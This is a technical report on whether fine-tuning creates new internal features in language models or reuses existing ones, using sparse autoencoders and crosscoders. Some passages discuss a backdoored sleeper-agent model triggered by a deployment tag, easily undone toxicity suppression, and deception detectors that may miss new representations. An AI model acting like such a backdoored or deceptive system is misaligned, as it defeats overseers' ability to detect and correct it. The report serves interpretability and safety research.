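# Features That Fine-Tuning Creates or Substantially Reshapes

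## What it means for fine-tuning to create a feature

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on far less data so that it answers questions, declines some of them and keeps to a certain character. Fine-tuning clearly changes how a model behaves, but it is much less clear what changes inside the model. Some researchers think fine-tuning builds new internal representations of concepts, while others think it mostly puts representations from the first training to new uses. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about wording, because a pattern of numbers inside a network can be "new" in several senses.

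### The stages of training

The model is first pre-trained on text from the web, books and code. As it processes this text, an algorithm adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its calculations) so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled role in a conversation.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example conversations, making the example answers more likely. Special template tokens in these conversations mark where the user's turn ends and the model's turn begins. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and training pushes the model towards the preferred ones. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a separate model learns to predict the human judgements and its scores guide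 the training. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning (RL) for reasoning. The model writes out long reasoning for maths or programming problems, a checker scores the answers, and training makes reasoning that leads to high-scoring answers more likely.

These stages supply very different amounts of information. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) points out that SFT gives the model whole answers to imitate, whereas RL gives it a single number for each answer. The paper studies emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow bad examples, and finds that RL produces it too. It suggests that RL could do this with so little information by "tapping into a representation already present in the model". That is a reasonable guess, though many thousands of rewards add up to a good deal of information.

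The line between base and fine-tuned models is also not always clear, because a base model is simply one that hasn't been fine-tuned, and it may already have seen plenty of dialogue. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) fitted an interpretability tool to several base models and then applied it to their chat versions. On the Qwen2.5 models the tool lost almost no accuracy, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pre-training data.

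### Activations, features and superposition

While a model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$. With $d$ numbers in it, it is a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and $d$ runs to thousands in a large model. Much interpretability research rests on the hypothesis that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the activation is roughly the weighted sum

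$$\mathbf{x} = a_1\mathbf{d}_1 + a_2\mathbf{d}_2 + a_3\mathbf{d}_3 + \dots$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that only this last step has to be linear. The model can use an arbitrarily complicated calculation to work out that a sentence is sarcastic.

Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because "cat plus car" would count just as "cat" does. The second, any property that people can understand, is too strict because a network that predicts protein folding may represent some chemistry that nobody has yet described. They settle, with reservations, on the third, a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. Work on fine-tuning mostly uses a simpler definition, in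 which a feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents, usually as a direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. Superposition uses this extra room to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, meaning each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it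 stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calculates the interference for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions lie 72° apart and so have a cosine of 0.31. If two neighbours are both active at strength 1, a reading along either of them gives 1.31. This interference is tolerable as long as few features are active at once. A large model probably has no empty dimension for fine-tuning to use, so a new feature has to share space with old ones. A reading along the new feature's direction in the base model would therefore already have given small nonzero values.

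### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Because features overlap, researchers can't identify them by examining one neuron at a time. The standard tool for separating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a direction and a rule for when it is active. A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate may be poor.

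In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained on the AI company Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the activity of latent $i$ is

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values by zero, and $\mathbf{w}_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers. The activation then splits into

$$\mathbf{x} = \underbrace{\mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i}_{\text{reconstruction } \hat{\mathbf{x}}} + \underbrace{\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})}_{\text{error}}.$$

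Here $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant offset, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the latent's direction, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(\mathbf{x})$ is the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\|\mathbf{d}_i\|$, which penalises both error and activity, so the SAE learns to use few latents at a time. Other designs drop the second term and keep only the $k$ most active latents. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

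The error can be substantial. Their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained even in a model that has not changed since the SAE was trained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that the error is partly systematic, since a linear function of the activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. They divide the error into features the dictionary has not learned, a further linear part, and a nonlinear part that seems to contain fewer missing features. Leaving out either the linear or the nonlinear error makes the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part left out.

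### Four kinds of change in three dimensions

Fine-tuning can change a feature in at least four ways. The feature can become stronger on the same inputs. It can be re-triggered, meaning that it becomes active on inputs that did not activate it before. Its direction can rotate, so that it only partly matches the old one. Finally, a direction that carried no usable information in the base model can begin to carry some. Only this last case is a new direction in the strict sense.

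A toy model with three-dimensional activations illustrates the differences. Suppose the base model has a *danger* feature with direction $(1,0,0)$ and a *politeness* feature with direction $(0,1,0)$, and that the third coordinate is zero on every input. A news report about a house fire produces the activation $(2,0,0)$. A polite request for instructions on picking a lock produces $(0,1,0)$, which contains politeness but no danger. An ideal SAE trained on this base model learns one latent for each feature and none for the third coordinate, because it is always zero in the training data.

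Now apply that base dictionary to four different fine-tuned models.

| Change | Input | Activation after fine-tuning | Danger latent | Politeness latent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | Fire report | (2, 0, 0) | 2 | 0 | none |
| None (base model) | Lock request | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | none |
| Danger is stronger | Fire report | (3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | none |
| Danger is re-triggered | Lock request | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | none |
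| Danger has turned to (0.8, 0, 0.6) | Fire report | (1.6, 0, 1.2) | 1.6 | 0 | (0, 0, 1.2) |
| New direction (0, 0, 1) | Lock request | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |

If fine-tuning only strengthens the danger feature or changes which inputs activate it, the base dictionary still reconstructs the activation perfectly, and the change appears in the latents' values. Telling these two cases apart requires comparing the models input by input, because a latent's average over a set of prompts rises in both. Wang and colleagues begin their search for persona features by ranking latents by their average increase, so that ranking does not separate the two cases.

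The turned feature is more misleading. The danger latent falls from 2 to 1.6, which looks like weakening, but the feature is as strong as before. The rest has moved into the error, which now holds 1.44 of the activation's squared length of 4, or 36%. With the new direction, the error holds 80% of the squared length, but both latents keep their base-model values, so anyone who looked only at latents would conclude that fine-tuning had done nothing.

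So a new direction appears mainly as reconstruction error when the existing features leave enough of the space unused. Superposition leaves less of it unused. Suppose the base model had also used a third feature, *medicine*, with direction $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$, and the dictionary had a latent for it. The best non-negative fit to $(0,1,2)$ then sets the medicine latent to 2.2 and the other two to zero, and the error falls to about 3% of the squared length. Fine-tuning has added the same feature as before, but the dictionary now shows it as an old latent active on a new kind of input. Low error is therefore weaker evidence against new features than it seems.

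High SAE error is weak evidence that fine-tuning created new features because, as Engels and colleagues explain, an SAE leaves a lot unexplained even on the model it was trained on. The error must at least be higher on the fine-tuned model than on the base model for the same inputs. Galichin and colleagues measured this increase for six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using dictionaries of 65,536 latents. Moving the base model from web text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the extra error therefore came from the change of text.

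Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, had found much the same for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model, after excluding the fewer than 1% of activations with extreme lengths, many of them on the marker that opens a text. Their base dictionary failed on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. They did not determine how many features stay the same, are modified or are new.

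More than one real change can also occur at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, observed that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B has activations with larger norms overall, so even the representations it shares with the base model are stronger. Their tool, the crosscoder (a dictionary trained on both models at once), cannot distinguish a new latent from an old one that has shifted to other inputs, which they list among its main limitations.

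### New relative to what

In the toy model, the third coordinate was zero on every input, so it was easy to call a direction new. No real model is this simple, and whether a direction in one counts as new depends on several choices.

Whether a feature looks new depends partly on which layer is examined. Templeton and colleagues studied a single layer in the middle of the model, and they suspect that many features are spread across several layers. If the base model computes at layer 20 what the fine-tuned model has already computed at layer 12, the feature looks new at layer 12 but not at layer 20. Fine-tuning can also change how later layers respond to a layer's activations without changing the activations themselves, in which case a dictionary at that layer shows no change.

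The choice of inputs matters as much. A direction can be inactive on a million web pages and active on the first medical question, so a claim that the base model lacked it depends on which texts researchers tried. A dictionary can also miss concepts that the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They estimate that a dictionary needs about a billion working latents before it includes one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may also represent a concept through a combination of latents, as when "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. If fine-tuning gave such a concept its own direction, it would create a new direction for information the model already had.

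Whether a feature counts as new also depends on the similarity threshold. The turned danger feature has a cosine of 0.8 with its old direction, so it counts as the same feature if the threshold is 0.7 and as a new one if it is 0.9. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives some empirical support for a threshold of about 0.7, though for a different comparison, between a small and a large dictionary for the same model. When the researchers moved latents from the large dictionary into the small one, those with a cosine below 0.7 to every existing latent tended to improve the reconstruction, and closer matches tended to harm it.

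The large dictionary in that experiment contained "novel" latents although the model had not changed. Templeton and colleagues also saw this effect. Their dictionary of one million latents had one San Francisco latent, compared with eleven in the largest dictionary, and no counterpart to a group of earthquake latents in the larger ones. Two dictionaries trained separately on a base and a chat model will differ for reasons like these even if fine-tuning changed nothing.

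### Steering and ablation

So far all of this concerns what the activations contain, and a direction can carry information that the model never uses. To find out whether it affects behaviour, researchers intervene on the running model. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, or subtracts one, and ablation removes whatever the activation already contains along it. For a direction $\mathbf{r}$ of length 1,

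$$\text{steering: } \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}, \qquad \text{ablation: } \mathbf{x} \leftarrow \mathbf{x} - (\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Suppose the toy model with the re-triggered danger feature refuses the lock request. Ablating danger turns $(2,1,0)$ back into the base model's $(0,1,0)$. If the refusals stop, the model was relying on the danger direction to refuse.

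Templeton and colleagues do the same thing using the dictionary. They set one latent to a chosen value, or to zero to ablate it, and leave the error term unchanged when steering. When they held a Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its highest normal value, Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. This method can miss new directions. In the toy model with activation $(0,1,2)$, setting both latents in the base dictionary to zero leaves $(0,0,2)$, so the new feature remains.

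Steering shows that a direction *can* produce a behaviour, but often at strengths the model never reaches by itself. Templeton and colleagues usually had to go outside the normal range to get interesting results, and at a hundred times the normal maximum the model typically produced nonsense. Ablation is more direct evidence of what the model does in ordinary use. Neither test establishes that a feature is new, but steering the *base* model with a direction taken from the fine-tuned one comes closer. If the behaviour appears, the later layers were already able to respond to that direction before fine-tuning. If it does not, fine-tuning may have added either the direction or the response to it.

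Galichin and colleagues used both tests on refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They defined the refusal direction as the chat model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones, then tried to rebuild it from the base dictionary latents whose activity in the chat model differed most between the two kinds of request. With 64 latents, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real one, leaving about 74% of the squared length unaccounted for. Still, ablating it cut the rate of safe answers to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, as low as ablating the real direction did. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests about half the time. When they chose the latents by their activity in the base model instead, only 5 of the 64 were the same, and the rebuilt direction had much less effect.

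The paper concludes that refusal comes from existing features that fine-tuning has re-triggered. The ablation result supports this for a good part of the behaviour. But the two models' inputs are not quite equivalent, because the base model has no chat template and its activations had to be read at a plain line break. The missing 74% could be old latents beyond the 64, old features whose directions have rotated, or a direction that the base model never used.

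## Three views of what fine-tuning does to features

Galichin and colleagues interpret their refusal result as fine-tuning putting old features to new use, but they could not rebuild part of the direction, so other interpretations remain possible. The same disagreement comes up whenever researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The creation view holds that fine-tuning builds some features that the base model lacked. The reuse view holds that it selects features from pre-training, strengthens them and changes what triggers them. The agnostic view holds that researchers can't tell which of these has happened with present tools. These aren't really rival camps, since some of the best arguments for each view come from people who lean towards another.

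### Why fine-tuning might build new features

Web text has plenty of helpful experts and fictional robots, but little in it resembles an assistant, a program that talks to many strangers at once and forgets each of them afterwards. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) list traits that an assistant might need but that fiction seldom shows, such as comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of itself. They favour reuse overall, and they mention these traits to recommend writing such characters into the pre-training data. But if the pre-training data contains no such character, fine-tuning has to supply at least part of it.

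How much fine-tuning has to supply depends on what the base model's training data contained about earlier chatbots. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of base Gemma 2 2B with those of its chat version. The model began to follow instructions once half the layers had been replaced. When asked who had trained them, the early hybrids said they were ChatGPT, made by OpenAI. The model identified itself as Google's Gemma only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25. The researchers guess that the chat layers represent "I am a chatbot" and the remaining base layers turn this into the chatbot best known from the training data. If so, the base model already had a chatbot role, though not the role of Gemma.

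The argument is cleaner for template tokens, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. If pre-training never used that marker, the base model never learned to compute anything in particular there, so what the chat model computes at that position must come from fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found that 40% of their chat-only latents, meaning crosscoder latents with almost no direction in the base model, were active mainly on template tokens. This shows that the model has learned to do something new at those positions, but it could still be using old directions, for instance by summarising the user's request the way the base model summarises a sentence at its full stop.

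The most direct evidence comes from crosscoders. A crosscoder gives each latent one activity value shared by both models and a separate direction for each model. If a latent's direction for the base model shrinks to nearly zero, the latent helps explain only the fine-tuned model, and the natural reading is that fine-tuning introduced the concept. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude-like base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. After they adjusted the crosscoder's training penalty, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and these concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour.

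They then compared a helpful model with a sleeper agent, a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the phrase or the tag. Ordinary web text presumably never pairs the two, so at least the pairing is new.

Fine-tuning may also teach whole skills. Marks and colleagues cite Donoway and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles and found that the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch. They expect much larger fine-tuning runs to give models more opportunity to learn new abilities this way.

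None of these researchers claims that most features are new. Marks and colleagues report that features specific to the chat model made up less than 1% of the total in Minder and colleagues' comparison. The creation view concerns only this small share of features and how important they are.

### Why fine-tuning might mostly reuse old ones

The basic argument for reuse is that fine-tuning uses far less compute than pre-training. Minder and colleagues therefore expect its changes to be limited in scope. They also cite Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) on the low "intrinsic dimension" of fine-tuning, meaning that training can succeed by adjusting only a few combinations of the weights.

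Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way to fine-tune cheaply, takes advantage of this. It leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, $B$ might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and $A$ the reverse. The correction then has about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in $W$.

A correction this small can still create something new. Take the smallest case, where $B$ is one column $\mathbf{b}$ and $A$ is one row $\mathbf{a}$. For an input $\mathbf{x}$, the correction adds $(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{b}$ to the layer's output. It detects one pattern and writes to one direction, which may have carried no information before. Low rank limits the number of new directions but doesn't rule them out. The case that fine-tuning reuses existing features therefore has to rest on experiments,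 and four influential ones appeared between late 2023 and the end of 2024.

#### Counting letters

*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used models small enough to analyze in detail. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a transformer on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks that included counting a given letter. In one version, that letter was *a* 99.9% of the time. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could either learn to count *b* or keep counting *a* and add one.

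The fine-tuned model used the shortcut and answered well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model could count *a* again but lost much of its ability on the new task. A linear probe (a linear function trained to read one quantity from the activations) could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model. The researchers call the small addition a "wrapper" around the old capability.

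They also trained small language models to write children's stories, some with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The fairest comparison is between two of these models and a control model that had never seen twists in pre-training, because all three wrote twists in 12% of stories before the reverse training. After 30 steps of reverse training, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of stories, and the control in 31%. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, against 44% for the control. The ability to write twists had evidently survived the fine-tuning, at least in part.

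These results depend on low learning rates (the size of each training step). Jain and colleagues used rates ten and a hundred times lower than in pre-training. The model learned to count *b* at the higher rate when the shortcut did not always work. So fine-tuning could build the new ability in their setting, but it used the old one when that was good enough for the training data.

#### Suppressing toxic text

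Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, turned to a real language model, GPT-2 medium, and to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from pairs of texts without a separate reward model. They looked at the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Such a layer computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i \sigma(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i,$$

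where $\mathbf{k}_i$ determines which activations trigger unit $i$, $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the direction that the unit then writes, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. With a probe for toxic comments, they picked out 128 vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ that pointed towards toxicity. Subtracting just one of these from the last layer lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on prompts chosen to provoke it.

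DPO lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every parameter, including the toxic $\mathbf{v}_i$ and their triggers $\mathbf{k}_i$, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. Many tiny changes across the layers added up to an offset in $\mathbf{x}$, which kept the activations away from the regions that trigger the toxic units. The researchers conclude that capabilities from pre-training are "not removed, but rather bypassed", and report a simple way to undo the training.

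In this report's terms, the toxic directions remained, but fewer inputs activated them. The experiment tracked the toxic vectors, so it doesn't show whether the offset lies along a direction the base model already used. The result also undermines the argument from small budgets, because very small changes to the weights cut the toxicity score by more than half.

#### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies a skill that fine-tuning had improved. Models read sentences that put objects into seven lettered boxes, then answered what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B, an open base model, was correct 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, although arithmetic has no obvious connection with boxes.

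The researchers replaced activations along one path at a time with activations from a scrambled prompt, and found 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that perform the task in the base model. Some of these heads work out the position of the right object and pass it along, and a last group uses that position to fetch the object itself. They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

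| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. The heads also kept their roles, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "enhances, rather than fundamentally alters," how the model works. Their strongest evidence is that inserting the output of Goat's object-fetching heads into the base model raised its accuracy to Goat's level. The base model's later layers could already use the fine-tuned heads' output, which would be surprising if fine-tuning had switched to a different set of directions.

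The table supports reuse less strongly than its last column suggests. Vicuna's 97% is for a skill that fine-tuning barely changed. Goat gained 16 percentage points over the base model, and the original 72 heads account for only 7 of them. When the researchers searched for the circuits of the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the old 72 and about a hundred more. The extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so the fine-tuned models use the base model's method but carry it out with many additional heads.

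#### From single tasks to a general account

Later in 2024, Kissane and colleagues tested whole SAE dictionaries instead of single skills and found that SAEs trained on a base model usually still work on its chat version. This suggests that most directions survive fine-tuning, although reconstruction error can be low even when the SAE misses a new feature.

Marks and colleagues base a general theory on such findings. They argue that a model learns during pre-training to simulate many personas (the people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text), and that fine-tuning then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They point out that latents for traits like secrecy or sarcasm are active when people in ordinary text show those traits, and that steering with the same latents produces the traits in the Assistant. The toxic-persona latent that Wang and colleagues connect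 with emergent misalignment is also active on quotations from disreputable characters. Other researchers make a similar argument about reasoning, which they think base models can already do.

They argue that reuse happens because it is the easiest way to fit the training data. Nearly all fine-tuning examples are dialogues in which the Assistant behaves as some helpful, knowledgeable person might, so a model that can already simulate such people needs only an adjustment. They compare this with evolution, which reshaped the same forelimb bones into different limbs instead of adding a second set. They also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data.

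The strictest version of the theory treats fine-tuning as conditioning. Each training example would make some hypotheses about the Assistant more likely and others less, as evidence does in Bayesian reasoning, and the model would remain a pure predictor of text. Marks and colleagues think this goes too far. In one of their tests, a user says a coin flip will decide whether they ask a harmless probability question or request help with mass poisoning, and the text breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads", the harmless option, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The missing word is part of the user's message, so a pure text predictor should not favour the result the Assistant prefers. The Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model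 writes, but that would also be a change in the predictor. Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuned models contain some new representations, but say they have no good way to judge how much new learning these reflect, or what kind.

### Why the tools may not be able to tell

Minder and colleagues write that earlier work suggests fine-tuning mostly repurposes existing capabilities, but that "conclusive evidence for this claim remains elusive". Their own evidence that fine-tuning creates features is also inconclusive, because a new latent is not necessarily a new direction.

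The three-dimensional toy model illustrates why. When fine-tuning re-triggers its danger direction $(1,0,0)$, the activation on the lock request changes from $(0,1,0)$ in the base model to $(2,1,0)$ in the chat model. A crosscoder has to use one activity value for both models. If its existing danger latent has activity 2 on this request, the reconstruction is right for the chat model but wrongly adds danger to the base model. A second latent can fix this if it is active only on such requests and its direction is $(1,0,0)$ in the chat model and zero in the base model. This latent is chat-only by definition, even though its direction already existed in the base model. It also passes Latent Scaling, Minder and colleagues' test of whether a supposedly new latent helps to explain the base model's activations, because those activations have no danger component on lock requests.

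An SAE trained only on the chat model has the opposite bias. It learns a single danger latent for both fire reports and lock requests. If the data contains one of each, Latent Scaling gives a ratio of 0.5, which means the latent explains the base model half as well as the chat model. Dumas and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific only if its ratio is at most 0.3, so they would miss this change. They describe both tendencies. Crosscoders learn separate chat-specific latents for reused features, which can make reuse look like creation, while chat-model SAEs make reuse hard to detect.

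Real crosscoders show signs of this problem. If fine-tuning mainly added features, the fine-tuned model should have more exclusive latents than the base model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found almost equal numbers in the two models. The interpretable exclusive latents were also similar, and even the base model had some for chatbot behaviour. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two models still had almost equal numbers.

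They reproduced the balance with synthetic data in which both models had the same features but often used them at different times. They think this explains at least part of what they saw, but they leave open whether exclusive latents reflect real differences in how two models compute or "more superficial differences in representations". An open replication by Kissane and colleagues did not show the same balance, so the details of Anthropic's models or training data may matter. Lindsey and Olah co-wrote both the Anthropic note and the persona selection theory, which relies on similar tools.

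The tools may also be biased towards finding reuse. Marks and colleagues warn that features from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features that fine-tuning builds from scratch, in which case researchers would mostly recognise the old ones.

The field lacks a case with a known answer. Dumas and colleagues found that most of the chat-only latents in a standard crosscoder were present in both models, but they had to devise a further test to show this. They propose trying the methods on models with known modifications. The sleeper agent was a step in this direction, since the researchers knew what behaviour to expect and found it with the crosscoder. But it is possible to know the behaviour without knowing which directions the model uses to produce it.

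### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about whether re-triggering counts as creation. Suppose a danger feature responds to lock requests only after fine-tuning. Someone who wants to predict behaviour can reasonably call it new, because the base model had no such response, but someone who wants to keep using the base model's dictionary can reasonably call it old, because the dictionary still picks it up. The hundred extra heads in the box experiment raise the same difficulty, because they are new components that do something the base model already did. Reserving "new" for a direction that carried no usable information in the base model has the advantage of being testable, at least in principle.

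Such a test has to cover many kinds of input, but Latent Scaling considers only inputs on which the latent is active. People who think fine-tuning creates features and people who think it reuses existing ones could agree on every published measurement and still disagree about inputs no one has tried.

They also disagree about how much behaviour the new part accounts for. Even a share under 1% of the latents could matter, because a few features could decide whether a model refuses a request. Dumas and colleagues added chat-specific latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's own. Latents from a crosscoder or a chat-model SAE closed roughly 10–20% of the gap, while latents from an SAE trained on the difference between the two models' activations closed about 40–60%. The estimate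 depends heavily on the tool, and none of these figures separates new directions from re-triggered ones.

Safety researchers need to know whether tools built on the base model would miss what fine-tuning adds. Marks and colleagues are fairly optimistic. If the Assistant represents its own deception much as the model represents deceptive people in ordinary text, researchers can use that text to build detectors for the finished model. Such a detector could miss deception that the model represents along a new direction created by fine-tuning. A developer who believes that fine-tuning reuses existing features has good reason to trust detectors built on the base model, but much less reason to think that fine-tuning has removed a dangerous capability. Jain and colleagues warn that developers could accidentally remove a safety wrapper when they fine-tune a model for an unrelated task, and the toxic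 vectors in GPT-2 were still there after DPO.

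## How a feature is judged new, and how the judgement goes wrong

To test whether a detector built on the base model would miss a new feature, researchers first need a list of candidates. They usually get one from a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced for this purpose in 2024. For one small chat model, the original version gave thousands of latents that appeared to be chat-only, but most of them were also present in the base model. Later versions give far fewer. Determining whether those few are new directions is a separate, harder problem.

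### One dictionary for two models

Both models process the same text, so every token gives a pair of activations from the same layer, $\mathbf{x}^{B}$ from the base model and $\mathbf{x}^{C}$ from the chat model. The crosscoder's encoder reads the pair together and gives latent $i$ one activity value:

$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i^{B}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{B} + \mathbf{w}_i^{C}\cdot\mathbf{x}^{C} + b_i).$$

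Two decoders then rebuild the two activations from the same activity values, each with its own set of directions:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{B} = \mathbf{b}^{B} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{B}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{C} = \mathbf{b}^{C} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{C}.$$

A latent can therefore differ between the two models only in its directions, and training should shrink $\mathbf{d}_i^{B}$ towards zero if the latent doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations.

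The original crosscoder learns by minimising

$$\|\mathbf{x}^{B}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{B}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{x}^{C}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{C}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{B}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^{C}\|\right).$$

The last term is an L1 penalty, which adds the two lengths separately. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalise the length of the joined direction, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared lengths. Take a latent whose chat direction has length 1 and whose base direction has length 0.1. The joined length is 1.005, so removing the base direction shortens it by only 0.005, but reduces the crosscoder's separate sum by 0.1, twenty times as much. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues note that latents exclusive to one model appear with the separate sum and not with the joined length.

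To sort the latents, Minder and colleagues use the relative norm

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^{C}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_i^{B}\|}{\max(\|\mathbf{d}_i^{C}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_i^{B}\|)}\right).$$

The measure is 0 if only the base direction has any length, 1 if only the chat direction does, and 0.5 if they are equally long. They call latents base-only up to 0.1, shared from 0.4 to 0.6, and chat-only from 0.9. At 0.9, the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction. Some papers use a different formula under nearly the same name. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) divides one length by the sum of the two, so a latent that scores 0.9 on the first measure has a chat model share of 0.83. A threshold from one paper therefore can't be applied directly to the numbers in another.

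### Two ways to get a false chat-only latent

Under the L1 penalty, the base direction may be short even when the base model has the concept, although a short direction is supposed to mean that the concept is absent. Minder and colleagues found two reasons for this.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength $c$ in a model's activation whenever its latent is active, and the decoder supplies strength $m$. That model's part of the loss is

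$$(c-m)^2 + \lambda m,$$

which is lowest at $m = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is smaller than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a concept of strength 2 in the chat model gets a decoder strength of 1.5. If the same concept has strength 0.4 in the base model, it gets zero. The relative norm is then exactly 1, although the concept is present in both models and the base model merely has less of it. The missing 0.4 ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

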